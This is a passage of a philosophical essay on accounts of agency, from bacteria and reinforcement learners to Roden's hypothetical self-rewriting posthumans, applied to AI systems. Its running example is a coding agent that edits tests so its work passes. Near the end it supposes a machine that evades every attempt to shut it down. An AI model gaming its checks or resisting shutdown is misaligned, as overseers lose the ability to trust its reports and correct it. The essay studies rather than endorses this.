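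The developer still can't tell from success on such tests what the system will do in a very different setting. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues in a comment on jbkjr's essay that the intentional stance may have predicted everything a system has done so far and still fail where nobody has tried it. To expect it to keep working, we need some idea of *why* the system is predictable in this way, for example from how it works inside or how its makers trained it. jbkjr agreed, but maintained that the intentional stance explains what we mean by calling the system an agent. So the developer can reasonably treat the system as an agent when she decides whether to lock the test file, but she should want to know more about what is producing its behaviour before she gives it access to the company's payroll.

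## Broad accounts, and accounts on which agency comes in degrees

Some philosophers and biologists judge whether a system is an agent by how it is organised, or by how it came to do what it does, rather than by how well anyone can predict it. They can count very simple creatures as agents without attributing beliefs to them, and they have reasons to exclude some machines that Dennett would include.

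### A bacterium looking for sugar

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from a description that hardly anyone would dispute: an agent does something by itself, in some environment, according to a goal or norm. They derive three conditions from it, each of which a system has to meet through its own organisation. Popa later borrowed these conditions for machines, but let the goals come from the machine's designers.

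*Individuality* means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. An observer can group a desk, a lamp and a pen as a workplace, but they form a unit only because she finds it convenient to treat them as one. If every agent depended on an observer in this way, the observer would need another observer to mark her off, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from the water around it.

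*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues found this hard to pin down. They considered saying that an agent supplies the energy for its actions, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. They also considered looking for statistical signs that changes in the system lead to changes around it. But someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it would look almost the same on such measures, because gravity takes over in both cases. They settled on a weaker idea, which they call modulation. In simplified form:

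d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

*S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of its environment, and *p* is some condition that affects how they influence each other. The equations for *S* and *E* mirror one another, since each state changes depending on both. The equation for *p*, which describes how the system sometimes changes this condition, has no counterpart on the environment's side. When the diver pushes off, she changes her situation from standing on rock to falling through air. She causes the fall, though she has little influence over it afterwards.

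*Normativity* means that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they don't aim at anything, so they aren't actions. A planet also lacks normativity, because it can't fail to obey the law of gravity.

A system can meet some of these conditions and still not be an agent. A kitten being warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warmth is good for it, but the mother does the warming. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. It makes its own membrane. It swims by turning its flagella, and it changes how often they reverse direction as the sugar concentration around it changes. It also needs the sugar to keep its chemistry going.

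Barandiaran and colleagues add that the bacterium's steering must depend on its metabolism. If one part of the cell steered by a fixed rule, regardless of the state of the rest of the cell, they would treat that rule as an outside constraint and not as one of the cell's own norms.

### Norms that come from staying alive

A rock stays as it is if nothing disturbs it, but a cell has to keep working to remain a cell. Its chemical reactions supply one another, and any of them would run down without the rest. So there is something the cell *ought* to be doing if it is to continue, whether or not it is doing it. Barandiaran and colleagues take the cell's norms from this. Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium's chemistry would fail without it, whether or not anyone is there to observe this, whereas a thermostat's failure to keep a room warm is bad only for the people in the room.

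A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, asks what makes the bacterium different from a flame or a hurricane. One answer she discusses, from the biologist Howard Pattee, is that an agent can select between alternatives. Di Paolo's later work suggests a more useful answer, that an agent must be able to improve its situation when conditions worsen. The bacterium can do this by changing course, but the flame does nothing different as the wax runs low.

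A harder problem is that people often act against their own survival. A hunger striker's refusal to eat is plainly a deliberate action. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that not all norms have to serve the body. They count habits, patterns of nerve activity and social life as processes that can also sustain themselves, so the hunger striker may be maintaining her identity as a member of a movement. This answers the objection, but makes it much less clear what can supply a norm. Nail-biting is a habit that sustains itself, yet it would be strange to say that a person who manages to stop has failed at something.

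The philosopher Tyler Burge's notion of primitive agency, also from 2009, avoids this problem because he doesn't derive all norms from self-maintenance. He asks whether the whole organism produces the behaviour, rather than one of its parts, and whether the behaviour serves the organism's natural functions. A paramecium that swims by beating its hairs is active in this sense, although Burge denies that it perceives anything. A heart's beating is useful but doesn't qualify, because the heart is only part of an organism. Burge's account is harder to apply to machines, because it isn't obvious what a machine's natural functions would be.

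Barandiaran (2025) keeps to his view in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*. He traces agency from the earliest self-maintaining cells to human autonomy, and says that in agents norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

### Do machines meet the conditions?

Machines can meet some other broad definitions much more easily. In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed that an agent is interactive (it and its environment affect each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside stimulus) and adaptable (its experience can change the rules by which it changes state). A program that gets better at noughts and crosses as it plays seems to be adaptable, but a thermostat isn't, because its rule stays the same.

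Floridi and Sanders accept that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the level at which we describe it. Someone who sees only a game-playing program's moves will say that its rules of play have changed, while someone who reads the code may find a single fixed rule for adjusting some numbers. Abel and colleagues make the same point about adaptivity in general. A fixed table of responses adapts whenever its input changes if any change in output counts as adapting, but it never adapts if only a change to the table counts. Tomczyk makes the related complaint that researchers who define autonomy as changing one's states and rules "independently" seldom say what this independence consists in.

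Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI systems meet even the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues. We can tell an AI system apart from its surroundings by its hardware or software, and the system must be able to draw this distinction itself to interact with them. It uses computing resources to change things and is often the statistically significant cause of the change. It also has a goal, such as reducing its errors or earning more reward. Longin thinks anything people program to do a job trivially meets this last condition.

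This makes the conditions easier to meet. Barandiaran and colleagues rejected both energy use and statistical influence as ways of defining interactional asymmetry. They also say that an observer or designer usually supplies both a robot's boundary and its standard of performance. Longin himself explains that their account requires a system to generate its own norms, but a goal written by a programmer doesn't seem to meet that requirement. He has shown that many AI systems are agents on a looser definition, closer to Popa's.

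Barandiaran and colleagues don't rule out machines on principle. They hold that being alive is enough for agency but not necessary for it, and they don't insist on metabolism. Suppose a program rents the computers it runs on, pays for them by selling its services, and looks for new customers when its balance falls. If it does badly, it stops running. This program has something at stake, and it acts to protect it. One might object that its owner could start a stored copy the next day, but laboratories revive freeze-dried bacteria too. The program is at least a much better candidate than a chess engine, which runs just as well after losing every game. (Roden's idea of functional autonomy, which he uses to describe very strange agents, is similar.)

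Tomczyk reaches a similar conclusion. She argues that a group, or a person together with a device they use to think, can meet the three conditions without itself being alive, but only because it has living parts. She expects that an artificial system that met them without any living parts would function just like an organism.

The test-editing agent doesn't meet the conditions on this view, because a failed test doesn't harm it and it will go on existing whether or not it completes the task. That seems the wrong reason to deny that it acts. If engineers connected the same system to a bank account that paid for its electricity, it might start to qualify, but it would still decide to edit the test in the same way.

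### Learning what leads to what

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for a source of goals in learning instead of survival. He begins with the American philosopher Fred Dretske, who thought that a system acts when it has learned to produce some behaviour in response to an internal state, and has learned this partly because the state correlates with some feature of its surroundings. For example, a bird that pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good learns to peck when its visual system detects them. A thermostat also responds to an internal state, but it has learned nothing, because its designer set up the connection.

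Butlin thinks that Dretske's account counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, an influential program from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, it assigned a probability to every category, and the training procedure adjusted the program to bring these probabilities closer to the correct answer. AlexNet developed an internal pattern that correlated with, say, pictures of pandas, and because of this correlation it learned to answer "panda". So it meets Dretske's conditions, but it isn't trying to achieve anything.

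Butlin argues that the difference lies in how a system learns. AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback includes the right answer and the system's output has no effect on what it sees next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward and the next situation, without the right answer, and what the system does affects which situation comes next. To do well, the system has to learn to do things that are rewarded only later.

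One common method, Q-learning, works by storing an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, the system corrects the estimate in proportion to

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the reward it has just received, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. Suppose a system can take a snack worth 3, which ends the game, or open a door, which earns nothing but leads to a second door with a meal worth 10 behind it. Let *γ* be 0.9, let all the estimates start at zero, and let the system correct each one by the full amount. (Most systems correct by only a fraction.)

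1. The first time through, it opens the first door. It gets nothing and expects nothing from the second door, so its estimate for the first door stays at 0.
2. It opens the second door and gets the meal. Its estimate for the second door rises to 10.
3. The next time it opens the first door, the correction is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The first door is now worth 9 to it, and it will pass up the snack.

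It now opens the first door *because* of what that leads to. Butlin makes this the mark of agency. On his view, something is an agent if it has learned to produce outputs in response to inputs through a process that is sensitive to how its outputs affect later inputs and works to bring in more reward over a whole series of exchanges. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score, counts as an agent. A program that only plans with a model its makers provided doesn't count, because it hasn't learned.

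On this account, whether a system is an agent depends heavily on its history. Engineers could use supervised learning to train a second program to copy every move DQN makes. Butlin says the copy wouldn't be an agent, because its training took no account of where the moves led. He also accepts that a chance replica of a living person wouldn't be an agent at first, much as Davidson denied thoughts to an imagined copy of himself created by a chance lightning strike. This reliance on history is hard to accept if we want the idea of agency to help us deal with machines, because an opponent would find DQN and its copy equally hard to beat.

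Butlin's emphasis on history gives a simple answer to whether a system is still an agent after training stops. Kenton and colleagues are inclined to count the whole training process as the agent, because the system no longer adapts once it is frozen. Butlin holds that the frozen system is still an agent, because what it learned still explains what it does.

Language models that have learned only to predict the next word aren't agents on Butlin's account, because their answers during training don't affect what they see next. He noted in 2022 that developers were already adding reinforcement learning. Suppose developers used it to train the test-editing agent on whole programming tasks, and the agent began editing tests because edits led to passing tests and passing tests led to reward. The edit would then be an action by Butlin's standard even if it were only a habit, so we could no longer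 deny that the system acted by pointing out that training merely gave it a habit.

### The lever and the chain

Even so, a habit seems a poor sort of action. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) holds that reinforcement learners that search ahead using a model of their environment have a form of agency we can reasonably call action for reasons.

Suppose pressing a lever yields food worth 10, and pulling a chain yields water worth 6. One system stores a value for each action. Another stores the outcome of each action and, separately, the value of each outcome. After training, both press the lever. An experimenter then makes the food worthless away from the lever, for example by letting an animal eat it and fall ill.

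| | Before | After the food loses its value |
|---|---|---|
| Stored action values | Lever 10, chain 6: presses the lever | Lever 10, chain 6: presses the lever |
| Model of outcomes | Lever → food (10), chain → water (6): presses the lever | Lever → food (0), chain → water (6): pulls the chain |

The system with stored action values keeps pressing the lever because it can correct its estimate of the lever's value only by pressing and getting the worthless food. If it corrects by a tenth of the error each time, the estimate falls from 10 to 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 and then 5.9, so it takes five presses before it switches to the chain. The other system switches at once. In 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported an experiment of this kind with rats, which pressed a lever less after they had learned to associate its food with illness. Experimenters usually run the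 final test without delivering food, so that the animals can't relearn the lever's value by pressing it.

The system with a model of outcomes has something very like Davidson's primary reason. It assigns a value to food and represents the lever as a way of getting food, and together these explain why it presses the lever. Once the food is worthless to it, the same information about the lever no longer counts in favour of pressing.

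Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that this shows only that the system controls its behaviour by its goals. A person's brain also predicts the results of her arm movements, but we wouldn't call those calculations her reasons, since she can't think about or experience them. He suggests that acting for reasons requires beliefs that belong to the system itself and an ability to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

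The example of the arm shows that a calculation inside an agent needn't be the agent's own reasoning. But the calculation about the lever determines what the whole system does, and there is no separate person who is unaware of it. Requiring reflection is also too strict for ordinary action. A cook who adds sage to improve the stew has a reason whether or not she reflects on it, and a two-year-old who drags a chair over to reach the biscuits very likely has one too.

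Some would require for agency itself what Butlin requires for acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) says the essential property of agents is the ability to model what would happen if they acted in different ways. On this view, a system with only stored action values would not be an agent at all.

A developer could try a similar experiment on the test-editing agent. She could tell it that nobody will look at the test results any more because a colleague will check the program by hand. A system with only a habit would carry on editing the tests. If it starts repairing the program instead, that is some evidence that it edited the tests for the sake of the result. The evidence would be stronger if she announced the change in a way the system was unlikely to have met in training, since it might also have a habit of leaving tests alone when someone says they don't matter.

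### Too few agents, or too many

Longin complains that narrow accounts count too few things as agents and broad ones too many. In his view, no artificial system has the beliefs and desires that Davidson requires, so on a narrow account a chatbot and a calculator are equally far from being agents. On a broad account, nearly every AI system qualifies, and again we have no way to describe the differences between them. He adds that narrow accounts have trouble with children and with much of what adults do automatically.

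The charge against broad accounts is weaker than it looks, because Barandiaran and colleagues would deny agency to most of the machines that Longin counts as agents. It also matters what we want the word "agent" for. A biologist who wants to know how action began needs a definition that includes bacteria, but she doesn't need it to distinguish bacteria from people. Biologists apply the word "animal" to both sponges and chimpanzees for similar reasons.

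Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, agree that the usual thresholds copy the human case too closely, but they want a better threshold, not a sliding scale. On their model, an agent's actions and goals depend on what it has learned as an individual, what it can do, and what its environment allows, and its actions change these factors in turn. A cat that has taken to pushing mugs off tables is an agent. A Mars rover isn't, because people prescribe what it does. Bacteria probably aren't either, since van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that how a single-celled organism reacts depends on its kind, not on what it has learned individually.

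They held in 2024 that language models weren't yet agents, but saw a possible route to agency in combining two kinds of existing system. One was a simulated village whose characters ran on a language model and kept records of their experiences. The other was Coscientist, which used a language model to plan and carry out chemistry experiments.

They argue that we need a threshold because we treat agents differently. We merely rely on machines, but we can trust agents like ourselves to work without supervision, so we need to know which we are dealing with. But a cat is an agent on their own view, and the sensible way to deal with a cat is to keep breakable things out of its reach, not to trust it. Whether we need safeguards depends on what a system is likely to do, and we can usually judge that better from a detailed description of the system than from the word "agent". Where we do need a yes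 or no, we can draw a line on a scale, as a school does when it sets a pass mark for an exam marked out of 100.

Longin proposes a scale of this kind, with the broad account at the bottom, the narrow account at the top and other sets of conditions in between. His main suggestion for the middle comes from Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly, who wanted to explain how young children and apes can succeed at tasks that involve tracking what others believe, without representing beliefs as such. An agent at this level can link movements to goals, notice where objects are, and register them so that it can act on their last known position. Longin thinks few AI systems meet these conditions, because they don't attribute goals to what they observe.

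This looks more like a measure of social understanding than of agency. An octopus that lives alone might be bad at working out what other animals want but very good at getting a crab out of a jar. A single scale also forces us to rank systems that may simply differ, such as a bacterium, which keeps itself alive, and a chess engine, which plans many moves ahead.

### Five dimensions

Dung avoids this by giving each system a profile on five dimensions:

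- **Goal-directedness.** At the minimum, the system seeks out certain states in many kinds of situation and keeps to them when something disturbs it, so that it helps to describe it as having goals. At a high level, it chooses as the chain-puller does, by working out which outcomes its actions would have and how good they are.
- **Autonomy.** The system can start behaving without someone setting it off, and at a high level it relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers or its genes supplied.
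- **Efficacy.** It affects the world without needing anyone else to carry out its decisions.
- **Planning.** It has learned to take steps that are useful only for what comes later. The further ahead it can plan, the higher it scores.
- **Intentionality.** It acts for reasons, which for Dung means that it has beliefs and, at least in the clearest cases, can reflect on its reasons.

Dung requires an agent to be at least minimally goal-directed, so a robot that moved entirely at random wouldn't count as one, even if it needed no help from anyone. Above that minimum, the other four dimensions can vary separately. One system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Dung leaves out consciousness, partly because it is so hard to investigate. He deliberately assumes that artificial agents are possible, since an account that excluded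 them couldn't describe how they differ.

The four test cases come out roughly as follows by Dung's criteria.

| | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chess engine | Test-editing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal at most | Minimal | High, but only in chess | Minimal; high if it passes a test like the lever and chain |
| Autonomy | Runs by itself, learns nothing | Moves by itself, learns little | Learned by itself, but waits for a game | Waits for a task, then works alone |
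| Efficacy | High, over one heater | High, over its immediate surroundings | Low | Low to middling |
| Planning | None | None | Many moves ahead | Over the length of a task |
| Intentionality | None | None | None | Disputed |

Dung gives the living organism and the chess engine as examples of minimal goal-directedness, but a chess engine that searches ahead scores higher here because it compares the positions its moves would lead to. It also plans if it learned to play as AlphaZero did.

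The entries for the test-editing agent differ most from what Dung said in 2024. He held that language models lacked autonomy and efficacy, because they did nothing until prompted and produced only text that a person had to act on. He made an exception for models with additional tools, and that exception now covers many systems. The test-editing agent still waits for a task, but it then opens files, changes them and runs programs without asking, so nobody has to copy its text into the test file.

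The thermostat scores high on efficacy because it acts directly on the physical world with no one supervising it, which is what Dung requires. So by his rule for comparisons, we can't say that the chess engine has more agency than the thermostat, if the thermostat counts as an agent at all. Dung also accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency. It would be more natural to say they are full agents with very little power to carry out their decisions. His distinction between physical and virtual surroundings is also hard to apply to software. Someone who edits a payroll program's code changes only files, but the edit may stop people from getting paid.

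Even so, the profile is more useful than a verdict on whether the system is an agent. A developer deciding whether to lock the test file should look at the system's efficacy and planning. If she wants to know whether telling the system that the test doesn't matter will stop it, she should find out whether outcomes or habits control its behaviour. She can answer both questions without knowing whether the system can reflect on its reasons.

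### Beliefs that are only partly like ours

Intentionality is the hardest of these dimensions to score, because it depends on whether a system has beliefs. A graded account can treat belief as a matter of degree. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, proposes that we might see large language models as "minimal cognitive agents", with limited versions of beliefs, desires and intentions, and perhaps few other mental states.

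Shevlin distinguishes "deep" mental concepts, which depend on how a state comes about inside a creature, from "shallow" ones, which depend mostly on what the state does. Nausea is a deep concept, since something without the right kind of body probably can't have it. He thinks belief and desire are shallower. If we say a colleague who buys a lottery ticket every week wants to win, we are describing a lasting pattern in what he does rather than a particular episode in his head. Shevlin imagines aliens who have an industrial civilisation but no pain, hunger or emotions that we would recognise. We might need new concepts for much of their psychology, but it is hard to see how we could make sense of what they do without something like belief and desire.

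He compares this with eyesight. Vertebrates and insects detect light with different kinds of cell, which respond to it in electrically opposite ways. Explaining vertebrate vision requires mentioning the vertebrate kind of cell, but explaining vision in general doesn't. Similarly, some of the features that psychologists find in human belief, such as discomfort at contrary evidence, may be specific to it.

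An obvious objection is that chess computers will have beliefs too. Shevlin replies that a chess computer's "beliefs" cover only the game, and that it can't combine them with anything else. A language model's belief-like states cover nearly everything people write about, and the model can combine them to reach new conclusions and, if it has tools, use them to guide what it does. This usefully applies Davidson's holism to a graded account, in which the more a state connects with other states, the more it resembles a belief. A chess engine's estimate that its queen is in danger connects with hardly any other states.

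Model states also differ from typical human beliefs. Much of what a model picks up in a conversation disappears when it ends, and nothing suggests that the model is upset to find that it was wrong. Shevlin points out that human beliefs vary in the same respects. A belief about where one left one's glasses comes and goes without any feeling, while a religious belief may last a lifetime. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they often don't draw the obvious conclusions, such as that the real relative must be somewhere else. The philosopher Andy Egan suggests that delusions of this kind lie halfway between belief and imagination. Shevlin therefore recommends asking how far a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states and how much feeling it carries, instead of whether it is "really" a belief.

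This describes mixed cases well, but it doesn't show that every mixed case contains some belief. A weather map responds to evidence and is useful for many different inferences, but it has no beliefs. Shevlin's proposal requires a system's states to guide what the system itself does, so his strongest examples come from systems that use tools. He also sets aside whether a model's states are really *about* anything, and a philosopher who thinks they aren't can reject the whole scale.

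### Did we read the dimensions off ourselves?

A graded account can give low scores to creatures unlike us and still use humans as its measure. Adult humans score high on all five of Dung's dimensions, and none of them would let a bacterium outscore a healthy person. He chose the dimensions partly because other researchers had already connected them with agency, and much of that research began with people. The human starting point is clearest in intentionality, where Dung bases the demand for reflection on what philosophers have said about humans. But he tries to avoid copying human belief by borrowing an account that Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak developed for animals. On that account, a creature's information must be separable from its motives, combine with other information and change in response to new evidence.

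The same objection applies to Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, who criticise others for modelling agency on humans but then model it on humans and the higher animals. Barandiaran and colleagues start from cases less like humans, but they also defend their conditions by appeal to how people ordinarily use words like "action". They do warn against projecting human ideas onto simple agents. For example, we see a bacterium swimming through space towards sugar, but the bacterium has access only to a signal that grows stronger or weaker, and has no notion of space.

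Where a dimension came from doesn't settle whether it is a good one. People first thought about heat because some things felt hot, but physicists now measure temperatures that nobody could survive. They could extend the scale because they had found something that explained the feelings and existed without them. The difference between stored action values and a model of outcomes is arguably similar. Psychologists have studied it in rats, engineers can build it into machines, and it predicts what both will do when the food loses its value. There is no comparable test for reflecting on one's reasons that works across such different systems. Dung suggests that a machine's explicit verbal reasoning could provide evidence, but a language model has learned from many examples of people explaining themselves, so it may only be imitating them.

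Goal-directedness is the dimension that needs the most care, because Dung makes it a condition of having any agency at all. Like Dennett, he takes goals to be patterns that exist whether or not anyone notices them, but people scoring a system may miss a goal they can't put into words. They would then give the system zero for goal-directedness and wrongly conclude that it wasn't an agent.

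## The view that some agents could lie beyond human understanding

If people can miss a goal because they can't put it into words, they might miss some agents altogether. Roden takes this possibility seriously. On his unbounded view, humans can't work out in advance what every possible agent must be like, so there may be agents we could never make sense of.

Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, suggests that our technological descendants might be radically non-human and "thus unintelligible in human terms". The step from non-human to unintelligible needs an argument, because we can tell when an octopus is hunting or hiding even though it is very unlike a human being.

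Roden (2018) makes the idea more exact in *Disconnection at the Limit* by defining a posthuman as an agent that comes from the human world of people, pets and tools but now acts outside it. It might be an AI, a cyborg or a synthetic organism, and he doesn't claim that it would be better than us. He limits the definition to agents because a discarded phone has also stopped serving human purposes but isn't posthuman. So he has to say what an agent is without assuming that every agent thinks as we do.

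### Bounded and unbounded views

Roden sets out the bounded view as an argument:

1. There are conditions on thinking and acting that all agents meet.
2. Any agent that knows it is an agent can correctly infer that these conditions apply to all agents.
3. Humans know that they are agents.
4. So humans can correctly infer that all agents meet the conditions.
5. Posthumans, if there were any, would be agents.
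6. So humans can correctly infer that posthumans would meet the conditions.

Davidson's and Brandom's conditions both fit this pattern if we read them as applying to all possible agents.

Roden argues mainly against step 2. He doesn't question that humans know they are agents, and he assumes that posthumans would be agents too. But to infer the conditions on all agents from our own case, we would have to understand what our own agency consists in, and he thinks we understand very little of it. Time, for example, seems to flow continuously, and some philosophers have held that any experience of a world must have this form. But we can't tell by paying attention whether the flow really is continuous, any more than we can remember very fine differences in colour. He calls such features of experience "dark", because having them gives us little or no understanding of them. He thinks the same is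 true of our ability to interpret one another. We use it every day without knowing how it works, so we can't say which parts would carry over to other kinds of mind.

This is a good argument against anyone who claims to find the conditions for agency by introspection, but not against conditions that follow from what we mean by "agent". We don't need to understand our experience of time to know that something that never affects anything, including itself, doesn't act.

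Step 1 also survives the argument. There may be conditions that all agents meet even if we can't work them out by reflection, and we might discover some of them by experiment. In *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, Roden goes further and denies that any structure we could know in advance is essential to agency. But the lack of a proven limit doesn't show that anything could exist beyond it. To show that, he needs an example and some reason to count it as an agent.

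### Functional autonomy

Under Roden's first criterion, which doesn't mention human psychology, an agent is a system that maintains itself. Its *functional autonomy* is its capacity to exploit the world to survive and to become useful for other things in turn. Roden says that arthritis reduces functional autonomy, while learning a skill or getting fitter increases it. A robot that found its own power and spare parts, and traded services for what it couldn't find, would have a lot of functional autonomy, whether or not it could justify its actions to anyone.

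This resembles Barandiaran and colleagues' account of bacteria, and it has some odd results. Being of no use to anybody doesn't seem to make a hermit any less of an agent. A candle flame keeps itself going and is useful for reading by, so it may qualify as an agent unless we add Di Paolo's requirement that an agent be able to improve its situation.

In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer of *Posthuman Life*, the 2014 book that introduced the criterion of functional autonomy, wishes it had said more about the difference between agency and moral agency. A self-maintaining robot might act very effectively without being something we could hold responsible. This doesn't count against the criterion as an account of agency, but it means we can't use it to decide how to treat such a robot or what to expect of it morally.

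### The agent that can rewrite itself

Roden, in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, describes an agent that is meant to escape human understanding. It is *hyperplastic*, meaning it can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of its structure without losing its agency or its ability to make more. Suppose the taste of milk brings back unpleasant memories. A person might need hours of therapy to get rid of them. A hyperplastic agent can find the parts of its brain, or its equivalent, that store these memories and disconnect them from the taste.

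The argument relies on anomalous monism, Davidson's view of how the mind relates to the body. Davidson held that every mental event is also a physical event, and that whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers both. But he denied that there are strict laws for predicting mental events. In Roden's example, seeing blood in the kitchen causes Helen to believe that Justin has been murdered. A strict law covers these events when we describe them as physical changes, but no strict law links seeing blood to believing in a murder. Helen's beliefs depend on what makes best sense of everything else she thinks and does, and a physical description of her doesn't settle that.

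The argument then runs as follows:

1. Every mental state of a hyperplastic agent is also a physical state, so it can change what it believes or wants by changing its physical structure.
2. No laws connect physical states with mental ones.
3. So when it plans a physical change, it can't reliably infer what it will believe or want afterwards.
4. Nor can it assume that it will keep a belief until it finds evidence against it, because its next change might delete the belief whatever the evidence.
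5. So talk of beliefs and desires is useless to it, both for predicting what it will do and for stating its plans.
6. Such talk is equally useless for understanding other hyperplastics, whether the interpreter is hyperplastic or human.

Roden concludes that hyperplastics would need an entirely different vocabulary for describing themselves, and that Davidson's radical interpreter would be unable to interpret them. If he is right, Davidson's claim about laws allows for agents that the interpreter couldn't understand.

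### Does the argument work?

Philosophers dispute the claim about laws. Roden acknowledges this and cites John Bickle, who defended a way of reducing psychology to physical science that doesn't require laws connecting the two. Roden simply assumes that Davidson's position, or something close to it, can be defended against such objections.

Even if it can, step 3 doesn't follow. Davidson denied only that there are *strict* laws, meaning laws without exceptions. An anaesthetist has no exceptionless law connecting a drug with what a patient thinks, but she can predict very reliably that the patient won't make plans during the operation.

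The reply is that such rough generalisations work for us because our basic design stays fairly constant. A hyperplastic agent might have a completely different design next year, and what it has learned about itself so far might no longer apply. But an agent that can change everything about itself need not do so constantly. Suppose each alteration has a 1 per cent chance of removing a particular goal, independently of the others. The chance that the goal survives *n* alterations is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 90 per cent after 10 alterations, 37 per cent after 100 and less than 1 per cent after 500. If the agent alters itself once a month, we have years to find out what it wants and use what we learn. If it alters itself a thousand times a second, the goal will almost certainly be gone within half a second. The speed of change would therefore defeat an interpreter, and the absence of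 laws would matter little.

Davidson's interpreter never needed such laws, because she relies on what a speaker says and does. A hyperplastic agent could use the same method on itself by altering a copy of itself, watching how the copy behaves, and then deciding whether to make the same change to itself. The milk example also assumes more knowledge than the argument allows, because the agent can disconnect the right memories only if it already knows which physical states correspond to them.

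An agent that wants something also usually has a reason to go on wanting it, since a later version of itself with different aims probably won't bring it about. Roden grants part of this, since he supposes that every hyperplastic has an "Agenda", a list of what it wants its alterations to achieve, and that it won't make changes that would kill it or stop it from being hyperplastic. If it can tell which changes will preserve its aims, step 3 is false. If it can't, every alteration puts those aims at risk, so it has a good reason to make few of them. In both cases its aims should stay fairly stable. The only exceptions are hyperplastics that don't care what they will want later, and perhaps ones that have to keep changing to survive against competitors.

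The Agenda also makes it harder to deny that these agents have desires. On Roden's account, it can't mention beliefs or values and has to list states that the agent can infer from physical facts. But something that represents a physical state and steers towards it has something much like a desire. If an agent always acts to keep one of its parts below 80 degrees, we can say that it wants the part to stay cool, and we can predict a good deal from this. The word "want" can help us predict what the agent will do even if the agent has no use for the word, just as it helps us predict a chess engine's moves.

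The argument therefore succeeds, at most, against a hyperplastic that changes very fast and doesn't mind what it turns into. Roden calls hyperplasticity an ideal limit that may not be achievable in worlds like ours, and says he introduced it as "salutary not demonstrative". He also leaves open whether something very unlike a human could interpret hyperplastics. If something could, hyperplastics would be a counterexample to the claim that every agent must make sense to humans, but not to the claim that every agent must make sense to *some* possible interpreter.

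### If nobody could recognise it, what makes it an agent?

An agent of this kind raises a problem that Roden presents as a quarrel between Scylla and Charybdis, two sea monsters from Greek myth. Scylla thinks hyperplastics are agents that nobody could recognise, so the concept of agency applies to more things than we can recognise. Charybdis finds this absurd. She asks how a concept can apply to something if nobody could ever apply it, and concludes that hyperplastics aren't agents.

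If a hyperplastic can be an agent even when none of our tests would pick it out, we have to explain what makes it one. If agency instead depends on our practices for recognizing agents, "agent" may be only our word for whatever resembles us. According to Roden, someone who holds the second view can say nothing more informative than that "agents are the things we call agents relative to our background practices". That is little help to someone who wants to know what might exist after humans have gone.

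Charybdis is wrong to find Scylla's position absurd. Some whole numbers are too long for anyone to write out or test, but the definition of a prime still determines whether each one is prime. Even a word without a definition can apply to things we can't identify. Long before people could reliably tell gold from fool's gold, the word "gold" referred to whatever had the same underlying nature as their samples. If the agents we know share some form of organisation that explains how they act, anything else with that organisation is an agent too, whether or not we could recognise it. If they don't share one, Charybdis is closer to the truth.

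Functional autonomy was a candidate for this shared organisation. Roden came to doubt it because a hyperplastic has no fixed boundary, temperature or design to maintain, and only its hyperplasticity stays the same. But a hyperplastic does maintain its ability to alter itself. By definition, this ability survives every alteration, and Roden supposes that a hyperplastic avoids changes that would destroy it. He could have said that this makes it an agent, and that we might fail to notice its agency.

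We might also notice that something is an agent without understanding it. Suppose engineers try to shut down a machine and it gets around every obstacle, including new ones. They would have good evidence that it was pursuing something, even if they had no idea what or why. The hyperplastic argument shows at most that we couldn't interpret certain agents, and it would take a further argument to show that we couldn't detect them.

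### Giving up criteria

Roden's response is more radical. His earlier position was that all agents maintain themselves, but his later one is that the concept of an agent is "maximally indeterminate" and no theory of agency applies to all agents. On this later view, we can find out what posthumans are like only by making or becoming them. Konior and Roden (2020), in *Non-Philosophy and Speculative Posthumanism*, discuss his similar remark that we have no philosophical access to such a possibility "prior to making it".

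Roden uses jazz to illustrate how something could act freely without following rules. The philosopher Ray Brassier holds that a free system acts on rules that it can represent and modify. But a jazz player who has learned that the chord G7 leads to C can play D flat 7 instead, because the two chords have the notes B and F in common. On Roden's account, the player hasn't violated anything, because the textbook "rule" is only a recipe for shaping what listeners expect. This is a reasonable objection to treating all agency as obedience to shared norms. But the other musicians can usually tell what the player is trying to do, so it isn't an example of an agent beyond our understanding.

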